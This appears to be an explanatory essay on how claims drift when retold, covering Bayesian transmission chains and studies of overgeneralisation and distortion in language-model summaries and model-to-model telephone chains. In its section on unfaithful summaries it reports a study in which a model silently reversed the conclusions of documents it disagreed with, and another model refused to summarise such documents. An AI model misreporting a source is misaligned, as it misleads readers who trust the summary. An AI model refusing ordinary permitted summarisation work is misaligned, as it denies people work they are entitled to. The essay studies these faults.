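So 37% of the chains have already switched, although only 10% of the messages came out wrong. Nearly three quarters of the switching comes from people who heard B and concluded that the speaker probably meant A. Their conclusion was reasonable because, given their prior, a slip by someone who believed A was a fairly likely explanation of what they heard.

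For the second step we also need the chance that a listener adopts A when the speaker holds A, which is 0.9 × 0.973 + 0.1 × 0.308, or about 0.906. The share holding A after two steps is 0.374 × 0.906 + 0.626 × 0.374, or about 57%. In general, the share after *n* steps is 0.8 × (1 − 0.532ⁿ), where 0.532 is 0.906 − 0.374. The table also includes chains that start from A, and chains whose listeners always adopt the more probable version.

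| Steps | Share holding A, starting from B | Share holding A, starting from A | Starting from B, listeners adopt the more probable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 91% | 10% |
| 2 | 57% | 86% | 18% |
| 3 | 68% | 83% | 24% |
| 4 | 74% | 82% | 30% |
| 5 | 77% | 81% | 34% |
| Long run | 80% | 80% | 50% |

The share of chains holding A stops at 80% because, at that point, as many chains switch from A to B as from B to A. About 9.4% of the listeners of A-holders switch to B and 37.4% of the listeners of B-holders switch to A, and each group is 7.5% of all chains. Individual chains therefore keep switching while the share stays the same. More generally, each listener brings the prior into the chain again, while the original message enters only at the start.

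### What the result depends on

The proof assumes that all learners share the same prior, that they know how often messages go wrong, and that each learns only from the previous learner's message. It must also be possible for the chain to move from any belief to any other. If no message ever came out wrong and none fitted both versions, a chain that started with B would keep it forever.

Real readers differ in their priors and do not apply Bayes' rule, so the model is a guide to the direction of drift more than to its size. The general pattern seems to survive some departures from it. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites work that found similar dynamics in learners that are not Bayesian. It also describes an experiment by Kalish and colleagues in which people learned a relation between two quantities from the previous person's answers. Within one to four generations they converged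 on a straight, rising line, whatever relation the chain had started with. In another experiment, which Acerbi and Mesoudi describe, the first person in each chain learned random pairings of made-up words and colours, and over 13 generations the pairings moved towards the colour categories of real languages. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) turns the method round and uses chains to find out what a language model's priors are, though it cautions that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. (The attractors that researchers have measured when models pass on whole texts come later.)

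The outcome depends on whether listeners sample. Sampling is a reasonable assumption, since people often match their choices to probabilities in learning experiments, but some listeners may simply adopt whichever version is more probable. In the example, such a listener who hears B gives A a probability of only 31%, and so adopts B. The versions then switch only when a message comes out wrong. This happens equally often in both directions, so the chains drift slowly towards an even split. Griffiths and Kalish show that the long-run result is the same over a wide range of priors, which in this example means any prior for A between 0.5 and 0.9.

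With noisier messages, the same listeners go to the opposite extreme, and everyone adopts A from the first listener onwards. This happens once messages match the speaker's belief less than 80% of the time, because a prior of 0.8 for A then outweighs any single message.

Vague messages, such as those produced by cutting a condition to save space, also favour the familiar version. Suppose half of all messages say only that researchers are worried about AI and power, which fits A and B equally well. Listeners who sample still end up at 80%, but faster, with 59% holding A after the first step instead of 37%. Listeners who adopt the more probable version now choose A after every vague message, and in the long run 92% of them hold it, which is more than the prior.

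### What a chain cannot get back

A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, applies to every chain of this kind, whatever its members believe and however they reason. Let X be the original, Y a retelling of it, and Z a retelling by someone who has seen only Y. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The later version can never contain more information about the original than the earlier one did.

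Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chain in the worked example starts from A or B. Someone who knows only what the first listener believes can guess the starting version correctly 77% of the time. This falls to 52%, barely better than chance, for someone who knows only what the fifth listener believes, and a sixth person can't improve on it by being more careful.

A student can correct a lecturer's spelling because the misspelt word still shows which word the lecturer meant. But a reader can't tell from "AI will want power" whether the original claim had a condition, since the sentence could be a retelling of a claim with or without one. A later writer who restores the condition is guessing, even if the guess is right.

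### Why going back to the source changes the outcome

More accurate retelling slows the drift without changing where it ends. If messages in the example went wrong 1% of the time instead of 10%, 21% of chains would hold A after five steps and more than half would after sixteen, but the long-run share would still be 80%. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) shows that a chain can preserve what it started with indefinitely if each learner gets a slightly longer training session than the last, whereas in a chain of summaries each reteller usually gets less text than the one before.

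New evidence can also keep a chain from returning to its prior. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) studies learners who inherit a belief and then make their own observations. Communication between learners limits how accurate such a chain can be, and the chain also needs observations that add to what learners inherited. The video-game players could make such observations by trying the inherited advice. These observations can improve a chain's knowledge of the subject, but they do not recover what a particular author wrote.

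The convergence proof and the inequality both assume that the original reaches each reteller only through the previous version. A reteller who reads the original breaks that assumption. Suppose everyone in the worked example reads the original and ignores the earlier retellings, but still misreads it 10% of the time. Each of them is then in the position of the first listener, so the share holding A stays at 37% from the first step to the hundredth. If they misread it only 1% of the time, the share is 5%.

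But most people who check a source have already seen someone else's version. If every reteller reads both, with a 10% chance of error in each, and treats them as two independent reports, the long-run share holding A is 43%. That is far better than 80%, but worse than reading the original alone, because the previous version contains earlier readers' mistakes. This may partly explain why the original documents did not restore the balance in Jagiello and Hills's nuclear chains.

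## How faithful is a single summary written by a language model?

A language model that summarises a document directly is like the first listener in the worked example. It has the original, so the summary's faithfulness depends on how often the model makes mistakes in that one step and whether they tend in the same direction. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee tested for one kind of mistake, overgeneralisation, which means stating a finding more broadly than the source does. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Of these, 4,300 summarised 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. The other 600 summarised full medical articles.

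Two coders read the conclusions of each text and looked for three features. One was the generic, a statement about a whole category without a qualifier such as "some" or a number. For example, a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide reported that two specific weekly doses beat a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the doses and the 26-week period.

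The coders also looked for findings stated in the present tense. One abstract said that drinking caffeinated coffee did not result in significantly more of a certain kind of early heartbeat, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it does not significantly increase them. The change of tense extends the finding from the people in the study to coffee drinkers in general. The last feature the coders looked for was a recommendation. Where an abstract said its findings had implications for government communicators, Claude 2 wrote that they should consider using more formal designs. The coders counted a text as generalised if it had any of the three features.

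### What the percentages and odds mean

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. For eight of the ten models, the table shows how many of the 100 summaries contained one.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbids inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
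| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |

Subtracting the original 20 gives the study's best-known result, that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. DeepSeek had the lowest figure, with the plain request, and LLaMA 3.3 had the highest, with the stricter one. These are net figures, so DeepSeek's 26, for example, is the 29 summaries that were broader than their abstracts minus the three that were narrower.

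Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion overall, although Claude 3.5 improved. Peters and Chin-Yee wonder whether telling a model to avoid inaccuracies works like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Temperature controls how random a model's wording is, and 0 is the least random setting. People who use a chatbot through its website usually cannot change the temperature.

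None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts, but this is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it sounds. Claude 3.7 raised the number of generalised conclusions from 20 to 40, and ChatGPT-4.5 raised it to 41. The paper counts ChatGPT-4.5 among the models that overgeneralise (p = 0.047) and Claude 3.7 among those that do not (p = 0.064), though neither result meets the stricter threshold of 0.025 that its methods section sets for these comparisons. The Claude models' summaries also became broader with each release.

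To compare the models with people, Peters and Chin-Yee took summaries of the same 100 medical articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise research for clinicians. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Odds are the number of cases with a feature divided by the number without it, so an odds ratio can be much larger than the ratio of the percentages. For example, the paper's adjusted odds ratio for LLaMA 3.3 is 39, but generalised conclusions rose from 20 to 89 in a hundred, about four and a half times as many. If 30% of the expert summaries had been generalised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 68%, a little over twice as many.

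People changed this finding twice when they condensed it. The paper's abstract restates the odds ratio as "nearly five times more likely". Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries. But the comparison with experts used only 600 of those summaries, and none of the 600 came from a Llama model.

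Nearly all of the measured broadening happened in medicine. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 already contained a generalised conclusion, so there was little left to broaden. The count was 91 in GPT-4 Turbo's summaries and 86 in Claude 2's. The study is therefore much better evidence of how models summarise unusually careful prose than of how they summarise texts that already make broad claims.

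### Is a broader conclusion a mistake?

Generic statements such as "this drug works" are often justified, and medicine needs them. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether any of the broader conclusions were true. They argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get one with the same scope as the original.

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that this standard treats ordinary interpretation as error. Abstracts in leading medical journals are some of the most cautious prose scientists write, and the same scientists generalise freely in their discussion sections. On this view, readers expect some interpretation in a summary. The expert summaries are also a narrow benchmark, as Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge, because a university press office might well exaggerate more than clinicians writing for clinicians. Grawitch is right that the study measures changes of wording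 and that some of those changes are harmless. But losing a dose and a 26-week limit matters to a doctor, and a reader who has only the summary can't tell whether its changes are harmless.

*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether readers expect summaries to generalise. In the study, 432 people, 192 of them laypeople and the rest with graduate degrees, rated how broadly 18 research conclusions applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("statins reduce the risk..."), in the past tense, or with a hedge. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the same conclusions 50 times each. Compared with laypeople, psychologists read the generics 0.32 points more narrowly and biomedical researchers 0.48 points more narrowly, while ChatGPT-5 read them 0.25 points more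 broadly and DeepSeek 0.53 points more broadly.

So the public can take a scientist's generic statement more broadly than the scientist meant it, even if a summary copies it word for word. Across all groups, people and models together, the more cautious past-tense versions were rated slightly more credible than generics, though hedged versions were rated lower.

When Peters and colleagues asked how best to report a moderately strong finding, 64% of people chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, and in one answer its stated reason was that hedging "can dilute the message". DeepSeek's choices mostly matched people's. These answers count against Grawitch's view of what readers want. They do not show how broadly ChatGPT-5 summarises, since choosing a preferred wording is a different task from condensing a text.

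### What is known about newer models

The newest model in the original study dates from early 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using only the study itself as the document, and the same generalisations did not reliably appear. He calls the test anecdotal.

The closest measurement on current systems comes from a harder task, writing reports from many sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) used an automated pipeline to take each report's main conclusions, collect evidence for and against them from the documents the report cited, and score how far each conclusion went beyond that evidence. On one of four sets of questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions were materially too strong, compared with 52% for Claude Opus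 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Current systems clearly still overclaim, but merging dozens of documents creates more opportunities for error than summarising one. The Claude models also did worse than the GPT models here, the reverse of the 2025 pattern, so the older study is a poor basis for choosing a summariser by brand.

Other benchmarks count hallucinations, content that the source does not support. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives similar rates for GPT-4o (15.85%), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (16.05%) and LLaMA 3.3 (16.44%), yet with a plain request these models overgeneralised in 45%, 20% and 69% of the medical abstracts. The two faults are evidently different, and a model's rate of one is a poor guide to its rate of the other. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), covers question answering and turning data into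 text as well as summaries, so the two sets of figures do not cover exactly the same tasks. Vectara, a company that ranks models by hallucination rate, has introduced a harder test for models of the GPT-5 generation, built on articles it does not publish.

A third fault appears when a model disagrees with the source. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), Zahraei, Singh and colleagues wrote 940 pairs of short documents in the style of an institutional research report. The documents in each pair were the same except that one reached a conclusion models accept and the other reached a conflicting one. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the conclusion as written, with or without a separate disclaimer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarized 99% of the documents it agreed with and 66.7% of those it disagreed with.

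Models failed in different ways. On documents about health, science misinformation and social bias, Claude's most common failure was refusing to write the summary, which it did 46.6% of the time. Users can at least see a refusal. One version of the open model Tulu 3 reversed the conclusions of 46.9% of such documents without saying so. This version had been through preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and teaches it to favour the better-rated one. Before that training, the figure was 6.2%. When Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt the pairs for a similar model so that faithful summaries counted as better, the gap between the two kinds of document fell from 21.6 to 10.7 percentage points.

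Preference training may also help explain overgeneralisation. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, the researchers suggest that people who rate answers during training favour ones that sound helpful and widely applicable, and that models also pick up broad claims from their training texts. Neither suggestion has been directly tested yet.

Instructing models to be faithful was again an unreliable remedy. It helped most of the fifteen models that Zahraei and colleagues tested but made five worse. Without the instruction, one of the five, Gemma 3 12B, had often restated claims and added a separate disclaimer. The prompt banned disclaimers, and the model's faithfulness on socially sensitive documents fell by 26 points.

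### Is summarisation a solved problem?

Pu and colleagues found in 2023 that people preferred summaries by language models to human ones, and concluded that conventional summarisation research was no longer necessary. Another study found that models summarised news about as well as professional freelance writers.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, disagree. They compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on material ranging from Chinese novels to European Union law. Three people rated each summary without knowing who wrote it. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence. In overall rankings, the human summary placed above any given model's 66% to 90%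 of the time.

Liu and colleagues explain the earlier results by saying that raters reward fluency when they make a single overall judgement. But their own raters also judged the summaries overall, and preferred the human ones. Scoring informativeness and faithfulness separately may have made these raters pay more attention to content, or the human summaries may have been better than those in the earlier studies. The disagreement about what readers prefer is still unresolved.

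Human summaries did better on factual accuracy when Liu and colleagues checked each claim against outside sources as well as the document. This is fair to a writer who adds useful background, but it tests whether a summary is true rather than whether it is faithful to the source. A summary of Carlsmith's report, for example, could give a sound reason to expect power-seeking that isn't in the report. When Liu and colleagues checked claims against the source alone, the human summaries fell below the models' average on one of the five datasets, a collection of popular science news.

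Readers' preferences are a poor guide to faithfulness. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 people with a background in machine learning or computing three kinds of abstract for the same paper: the original, the original edited by a model, and one the model wrote from the full paper. Readers rated the edited abstracts highest for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness and the fully generated ones lowest, although they could not reliably tell which was which. The model was the small Llama 3.1 8B, so the low ratings are weak evidence about current systems. Readers also rated whether an abstract seemed clear and trustworthy, not whether it matched the paper, so an edit that removed a condition from a claim could easily have raised the score.

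### Errors that would matter most in an alignment argument

None of these studies used alignment arguments, so their error rates may not carry over. The studies' error categories still help show which changes would do the most damage.

Changing the past tense to the present is a serious distortion when a summary describes experimental evidence. A summary that reports OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment as "AI agents seize resources" presents one result from one game as a general law. The premise about instrumental convergence then looks proven, although Carlsmith offered the experiment only as support for it.

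Tense matters much less for theoretical claims, and the coding scheme cannot detect the worst loss. The statement that under certain assumptions advanced AI systems are likely to seek power is already a present-tense generic. A summary that cut "under certain assumptions" would count as generalised, but so would the original, so the comparison would show no change. A hallucination benchmark would also miss the omission of one of Carlsmith's premises, since the source supports every sentence that remains. A model could therefore do well on both kinds of test and still drop a premise whose omission raises his estimate from 5% to nearly 13%.

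Turning a description into a recommendation is easier to notice, but it changes what the reader is arguing about. None of Carlsmith's six premises is about what governments should do. Concluding that "AI development should therefore stop" requires further premises about whether a halt would work and what its downsides would be, and a reader who rejects the policy may think they have rejected the estimate of risk.

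Models could also make an alignment argument sound weaker. When Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models real social media posts containing health misinformation, the most common error was softening a claim, such as changing "confirmed" to "alleges". A model that had learned to treat talk of AI takeover as misinformation might soften Carlsmith's claims in the same way. The available evidence is mildly reassuring, because every model faithfully summarized at least 86.6% of documents on political, moral and unsettled scientific questions when the prompt only asked for a summary. But when the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason first, the share it summarized faithfully fell to 30.7%, largely because it recast the documents as fiction, satire or thought experiments.

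## What happens when language models pass a text along a chain?

When one language model summarises another model's summary, mistakes could pile up or cancel out, or the text could settle into a stable form. To find out, researchers have run transmission chains like Bartlett's with models in place of people. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Content Biases in Transmission Chain Experiments*, report early results from 2023. In five experiments, they gave ChatGPT-3 material from earlier studies of human retelling. The model favoured much the same content as people had, including negative and threatening information and details that fitted gender stereotypes. This suggests that a chain of models would make a danger more prominent, although the results of later experiments are more complicated.

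The most detailed of these studies, *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026), ran 100 chains of 100 steps for each starting text. Each step was a separate call to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, which saw only the previous message and the instruction "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent." This instruction asks the model to select, so some of the losses described below come from following it. After the hundredth step, a final instruction asked the model to share the message with a human reader.

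### Which details survive

The first text was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. Ghafouri and Ferrara marked 26 details in it and tracked each one. After 100 steps, the message had shrunk to about 50 words and about nine details (34%) were left. Most of the lost details disappeared in the first 20 steps, and the number left hardly changed after that. The final rewrite for a human reader brought back almost none of them, as one would expect from a model that no longer had the article.

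Some kinds of detail lasted much longer than others. The half-life in the table is the number of steps after which half the chains have lost a detail of that kind.

| Kind of detail | Share left after 100 steps | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Place name | 100% | over 100 steps |
| Organisation, sum of money, quantities | 50% or more | over 100 steps |
| Dates, vote count, people's names | 25–50% | 7 to 57 steps |
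| Percentages, quotations, durations | under 25% | 1 to 3 steps |
| Hedges, and claims made by people in the article | under 25% | 1 step |

The estimate that hedges have a half-life of one step comes from only two phrases, one saying that the budget was "likely to increase" and the other that the mayor "acknowledged concerns". The second is barely a hedge, and two phrases are weak evidence about hedges in general.

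An end text printed by Ghafouri and Ferrara suggests that the model replaces some of the information it deletes, although they describe the process as compression, in which nothing is put in the place of what is deleted. In the original article, a councilman who had voted against the library plan argued that the timeline was unrealistic and the budget likely to grow, citing a 2019 parks project that had gone 40% over budget. In the end text, his argument appears as fact, and the library project itself faces a high probability of delays and potential overruns of up to 40%, the figure from the parks project. The end text also has the work running from January 2024, although the article gave no year for January.

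The text changes more in another printed example, where someone announces a move to Seattle for a job at a tech company and gives March 15 as their last day at the old job. By the end of the chain, March 15 is the start date of the new job. The person is also looking for a home in one of three named areas and insists on living near the light rail, although the original post doesn't mention housing.

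Two examples are too few to show how often models invent things. But a checklist of 26 original details cannot detect additions, so the only evidence that models only shorten the text, without adding to it, is the falling word count and a similarity score. That score compares the overall meaning of two texts, with 1 meaning identical, and it was still about 0.78 when two thirds of the details were gone. A chain can therefore stay on topic and score well while losing or changing most of what a reader would need to judge the claim.

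### Tentative and certain texts end up alike

For the next experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about whether artificial sweeteners help people manage their weight. The most cautious called the link speculative, and the most extreme called weight loss a "biological certainty". The texts' confidence scores, on a scale from 0 (no confidence) to 10 (absolute certainty), started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps they had all moved to around 4.4, and the gap between the highest and lowest had narrowed from 4.81 points to 0.60.

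This is an attractor in the sense used earlier. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, proposed a way to measure one. They score a property of each text, such as its length, at the start and end of a chain, and fit a straight line through the results:

end score = *I* + *s* × starting score

If *s* is 1, the chain preserves every difference between the texts. If *s* is 0, all texts end at the same score, wherever they started. The strength of the attractor is 1 − *s*. Its position is the score that a chain would leave unchanged. Setting the starting and final scores equal gives *I* / (1 − *s*) for this position.

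The sweetener results give a rough value for *s*, although Ghafouri and Ferrara did not calculate it. The average gap between the five more cautious texts and the five more assertive ones shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25. Dividing 0.25 by 3.06 gives an *s* of about 0.08, and so a strength of about 0.92, which is close to complete convergence.

The most assertive texts lost 2.27 points on average, and the most cautious ones gained 1.70. Ghafouri and Ferrara take this as a sign that models penalise overconfidence more than excessive caution. A simpler explanation is that the assertive texts started further from 4.4. A text at 7.2 has to fall 2.8 points to reach that score, while a text at 2.4 has to rise only 2.0.

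Scores for tone also don't capture changes in content. Two of the end texts sound about equally confident, but both differ from their originals in what they claim. One cautious original said that any effect on weight was hypothetical and that people's preferences "might simply shift elsewhere". Its end text presents this speculation as a finding, citing "recent research" that the original never mentioned, and says that people typically make up the saved calories by eating more later in the day. One of the assertive originals had called weight loss certain and beyond question. Its end text drops that claim and says only that people use sweeteners to help reduce calories and manage weight, not whether this works.

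*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) reports that when models repeatedly paraphrased medical texts, a growing share of the outputs expressed more certainty than the original. Shifts towards less certainty stayed rare, at under 15% for four of the five models. On another dataset, most of the change came in the first paraphrase. The medical result is consistent with texts settling at moderate confidence if most medical texts start below that level, which is plausible because medical journal articles are cautiously written. But the studies used different models, tasks and scales, so the result could also mean that some models don't settle at moderate confidence. It is safer to predict that cautious texts will become more confident than that overconfident texts will become less so, because the evidence for the second prediction comes mainly from one model and one topic.

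### Reasons turn into headings

Two further experiments tested whether an argument's structure survives. In one, the starting text set out three viewpoints on how organisations should handle personal data: that wider access brings benefits, that it creates risks, and that data practices affect trust. The text presented each as a view that people hold, and every approach as having drawbacks.

On average, 0.91 of the three viewpoints survived 100 steps. All of the starting texts acknowledged the trade-offs, but only 59% of the end texts did. Words such as "framework" and "pillars" became 74% more common, and instruction words such as "ensure" and "prioritize" nearly tripled. The end texts still took little position of their own. Another language model rated the texts on a five-point scale of advocacy, and the score rose only from 1.04 to 1.88.

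The 0.91 may slightly overstate the loss, because a viewpoint counted as present only if the text contained at least two of its keywords, and a model can express the same idea in other words. The final text that Ghafouri and Ferrara print still mentions pattern recognition, misuse of data and trust. But it presents them as a numbered list of trade-offs rather than as views that anyone holds, so a reader doesn't learn that people disagree about the subject.

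The other experiment put arguments in competition. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote four arguments on each of two issues, whether to allow apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes and whether a university should host a controversial speaker. On each issue, two arguments were strong, meaning they come readily to mind and seem relevant, and two were valid but weaker. They took this distinction from earlier research on public opinion and had a language model check it, but no people rated these texts. They measured each argument's survival by counting how many of its eight key phrases remained.

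When all four arguments were in the same text, the final versions kept 25% of the phrases from the strong arguments and 14% from the weak ones. When each argument was passed along separately, the difference nearly vanished. The environmental case for denser housing, for example, kept 34% of its phrases on its own and 14% alongside the other arguments. On average, sharing a text lowered the share of phrases kept by 15 percentage points for weak arguments and three for strong ones. With only eight arguments to compare, the difference between these drops was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), so the claim that competition eliminates weak arguments needs a larger test. Political direction made almost no difference overall, with 19% of phrases surviving from arguments for a proposal and 20% from arguments against.

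Even a strong argument may end up as only a label. The printed final text about the university speaker names free expression, educational value, physical safety and institutional reputation as the four pillars of a framework, and says universities have to balance them. But it gives no reason for or against hosting anybody. A summary of Carlsmith's report in that style would list incentives, alignment difficulty and power-seeking as dimensions of AI risk, without explaining how one leads to the next.

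### What happens to alarm

Ghafouri and Ferrara also passed along versions of a social media post about leaving a job after five years and moving to Seattle. Five of these ranged from a flat announcement to a post partly in capital letters. On a seven-point scale of emotional intensity, the most intense version fell from 6.75 to 3.65 and the next from 5.05 to 1.50. The flattest version fell by only about a point, but its score was already low.

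The kind of emotion lasted better than its intensity. In a second set of posts, each written to express one emotion, the judging model still classified 96% of the anxious posts as mainly anxious after 100 steps, and 94% of the angry ones as mainly angry. Disgust almost disappeared, and most of the disgusted posts ended up reading as hopeful.

The final instruction, to share the message with a human reader, then changed the anxious posts more than the previous hundred steps had. The share that still read as mainly anxious fell from 96% to 27%, and 55% now read as hopeful. For angry posts, the equivalent share fell from 94% to 59%. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that models have learned to treat "helpful" as "positive" when they write for people. This is plausible, but they did not test it. If the same happens to warnings, a warning could pass through many models intact and lose its urgency in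 the last message, the only one that a person reads.

### What readers made of the end texts

To see whether any of this affects people, Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 participants for each of the five kinds of text. Some read an original, and others read a version that had been through 100 steps and the final rewrite. The scores in the table are averages on a seven-point scale, except in the first row.

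| What readers answered or rated | Original | After the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the library article | 81% | 42% |
| Had enough information about the library plan | 3.49 | 2.86 |
| Cautious sweetener text: author is credible | 3.78 | 4.42 |
| Cautious sweetener text: author's confidence is appropriate | 3.72 | 4.74 |
| Assertive sweetener text: author is credible | 3.42 | 4.31 |
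| Privacy text presents several perspectives fairly | 5.90 | 4.85 |
| "I understand this issue well" (privacy) | 4.71 | 3.39 |
| University speaker text presents both sides fairly | 6.46 | 4.46 |
| Calm post feels genuine | 5.25 | 3.72 |
| Intense post feels genuine | 6.02 | 4.74 |

Correct answers dropped because the text had lost information, not because people remembered it poorly. Most readers of the final text correctly answered questions about the two facts it still contained, the size of the investment (78%) and the level of public support (88%). Almost none could answer the questions about new jobs (2%) or who had called the timeline unrealistic (1%), because the text no longer mentioned either.

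Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that readers trust transmitted texts more even though they learn less from them. But they asked about credibility only for the sweetener texts and tested factual knowledge only for the library article, so no reader showed both effects. The sweetener originals were also strangely written. One called sweeteners "vague alternatives to sugar", and the other called their benefits an "irrefutable fact". Readers may have been right to find almost any calmer version more credible. A fairer test would start from a well-written, appropriately confident original.

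Readers noticed some of the damage. They felt less well informed about the libraries and rated the privacy and speaker texts as less balanced. They were much less likely to notice an invention, such as the "recent research" in the final sweetener text, because they could not have known it was added along the chain. Readers of that text thought its confidence more appropriate than readers of the cautious original did, and they were more willing to share it (4.20 compared with 3.19).

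Opinions on the issues themselves hardly differed. Support for hosting the speaker was 4.84 among people who read the original and 4.71 among those who read the final text, although the second group was less sure of its position. Support for the library plan did not differ significantly either.

### How much depends on the instruction

These results all come from one model and one instruction, and might differ with others. Perez and colleagues ran chains of 50 steps with six models and three tasks: rephrasing a text without changing its meaning, taking inspiration from it to write a new one, and continuing it. They began with 20 texts by human writers and tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were. The more freedom a task allowed, the stronger the attractors. Toxicity fell quickly to almost nothing in all three tasks, but the mix of positive and negative texts changed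 little when the models were told to rephrase.

The chains' end results also differed between models. For example, texts grew shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini. The 4.4 in the sweetener experiment may therefore be specific to Gemini 3.0 Flash, and chains run with other models could settle at a higher or lower value.

Results after one step poorly predicted results later in the chain. When asked to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B wrote less toxic texts than Llama3-8B after one step, but after nine steps the Llama chains were much less toxic. A benchmark of single summaries could similarly mislead someone choosing a model for a long chain.

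Telling models to be accurate seems to help them preserve a message along a chain. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier telephone game with 15 agents, from which another team had concluded that models preserve messages well. The prompt had told each agent to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". When Zhou and colleagues removed those words, the messages strayed further from the original. The same happened when they told the agents to be inaccurate. The wording of the prompt can therefore make the rumour effect look weaker or stronger, and an instruction to share only "the important parts" probably makes it look stronger.

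Zhou and colleagues also criticise, more broadly, studies that use models as stand-ins for human society. They list six requirements for such work, including that the agents have distinct personalities and memories and cannot guess what the experiment is about. They judged that Perez and colleagues' study met none of the six. But in a later version of their paper, they say the requirements do not apply to research on how machines themselves behave. Under that exemption, these chains can count as evidence about models, but they are a poor basis for conclusions about how people spread rumours.

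The wording of the prompt also mattered in *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), in which small models translated English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. In one original news item, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. With Thai as the other language, the tenth version said that a bus was fined $50,000 after a large rock fell off it. By the fiftieth version, a rock had hit the bus, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation, and there had been an explosion.

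French did much less damage than Thai, probably because the models had seen more French in training and because it is closer to English. Chains that used several languages did the most damage. In the worst case, which used four languages besides English, the factual accuracy score fell to about 0.05 out of 1 by the tenth round.

Mohamed and colleagues reduced the losses by using a lower temperature and a stricter prompt that told the model not to add, omit or change any detail. At a temperature close to zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, whereas at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. Ghafouri and Ferrara ran their chains at a temperature of 1, so a lower one might have preserved more of their 26 details.

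Neither a strict prompt nor a low temperature is certain to protect a hedge. Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy made single summaries broader. A translator who obeys the strict prompt can keep everything, but a summariser has to drop something and may not treat a lost condition as an inaccuracy. The evidence on temperature also conflicts. Peters and Chin-Yee got fewer overgeneralised conclusions at a temperature of 0, but in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, changes in certainty were 9–20% higher when the models always chose the most probable next word, as they do at a temperature of 0. A low temperature makes a model more consistent, so if its most probable wording replaces "may" with "is", it will make that change more consistently.

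### Do models calm a message that people would inflame?

In the human chains about triclosan, negative statements outlasted positive ones, and worried people passed on more of the negative ones. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's model chains, certainty and emotion both fell when they started high. The experiments measured different things, so together they don't show that people amplify a risk and models play it down. The triclosan study counted statements for and against, and a text could lose every reassuring statement and still describe the remaining dangers calmly.

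Something similar happened in the library chain, where the end text omits the new jobs and the library director's praise for the plan, and turns one opponent's objections into "significant risks". Readers of the end text about the university speaker gave physical safety a higher importance rating (4.43 on a five-point scale) than readers of the original did (4.00). Both results fit Acerbi and Stubbersfield's finding that models favour threatening content. So models may keep a danger as a topic but describe it less forcefully than the author did.

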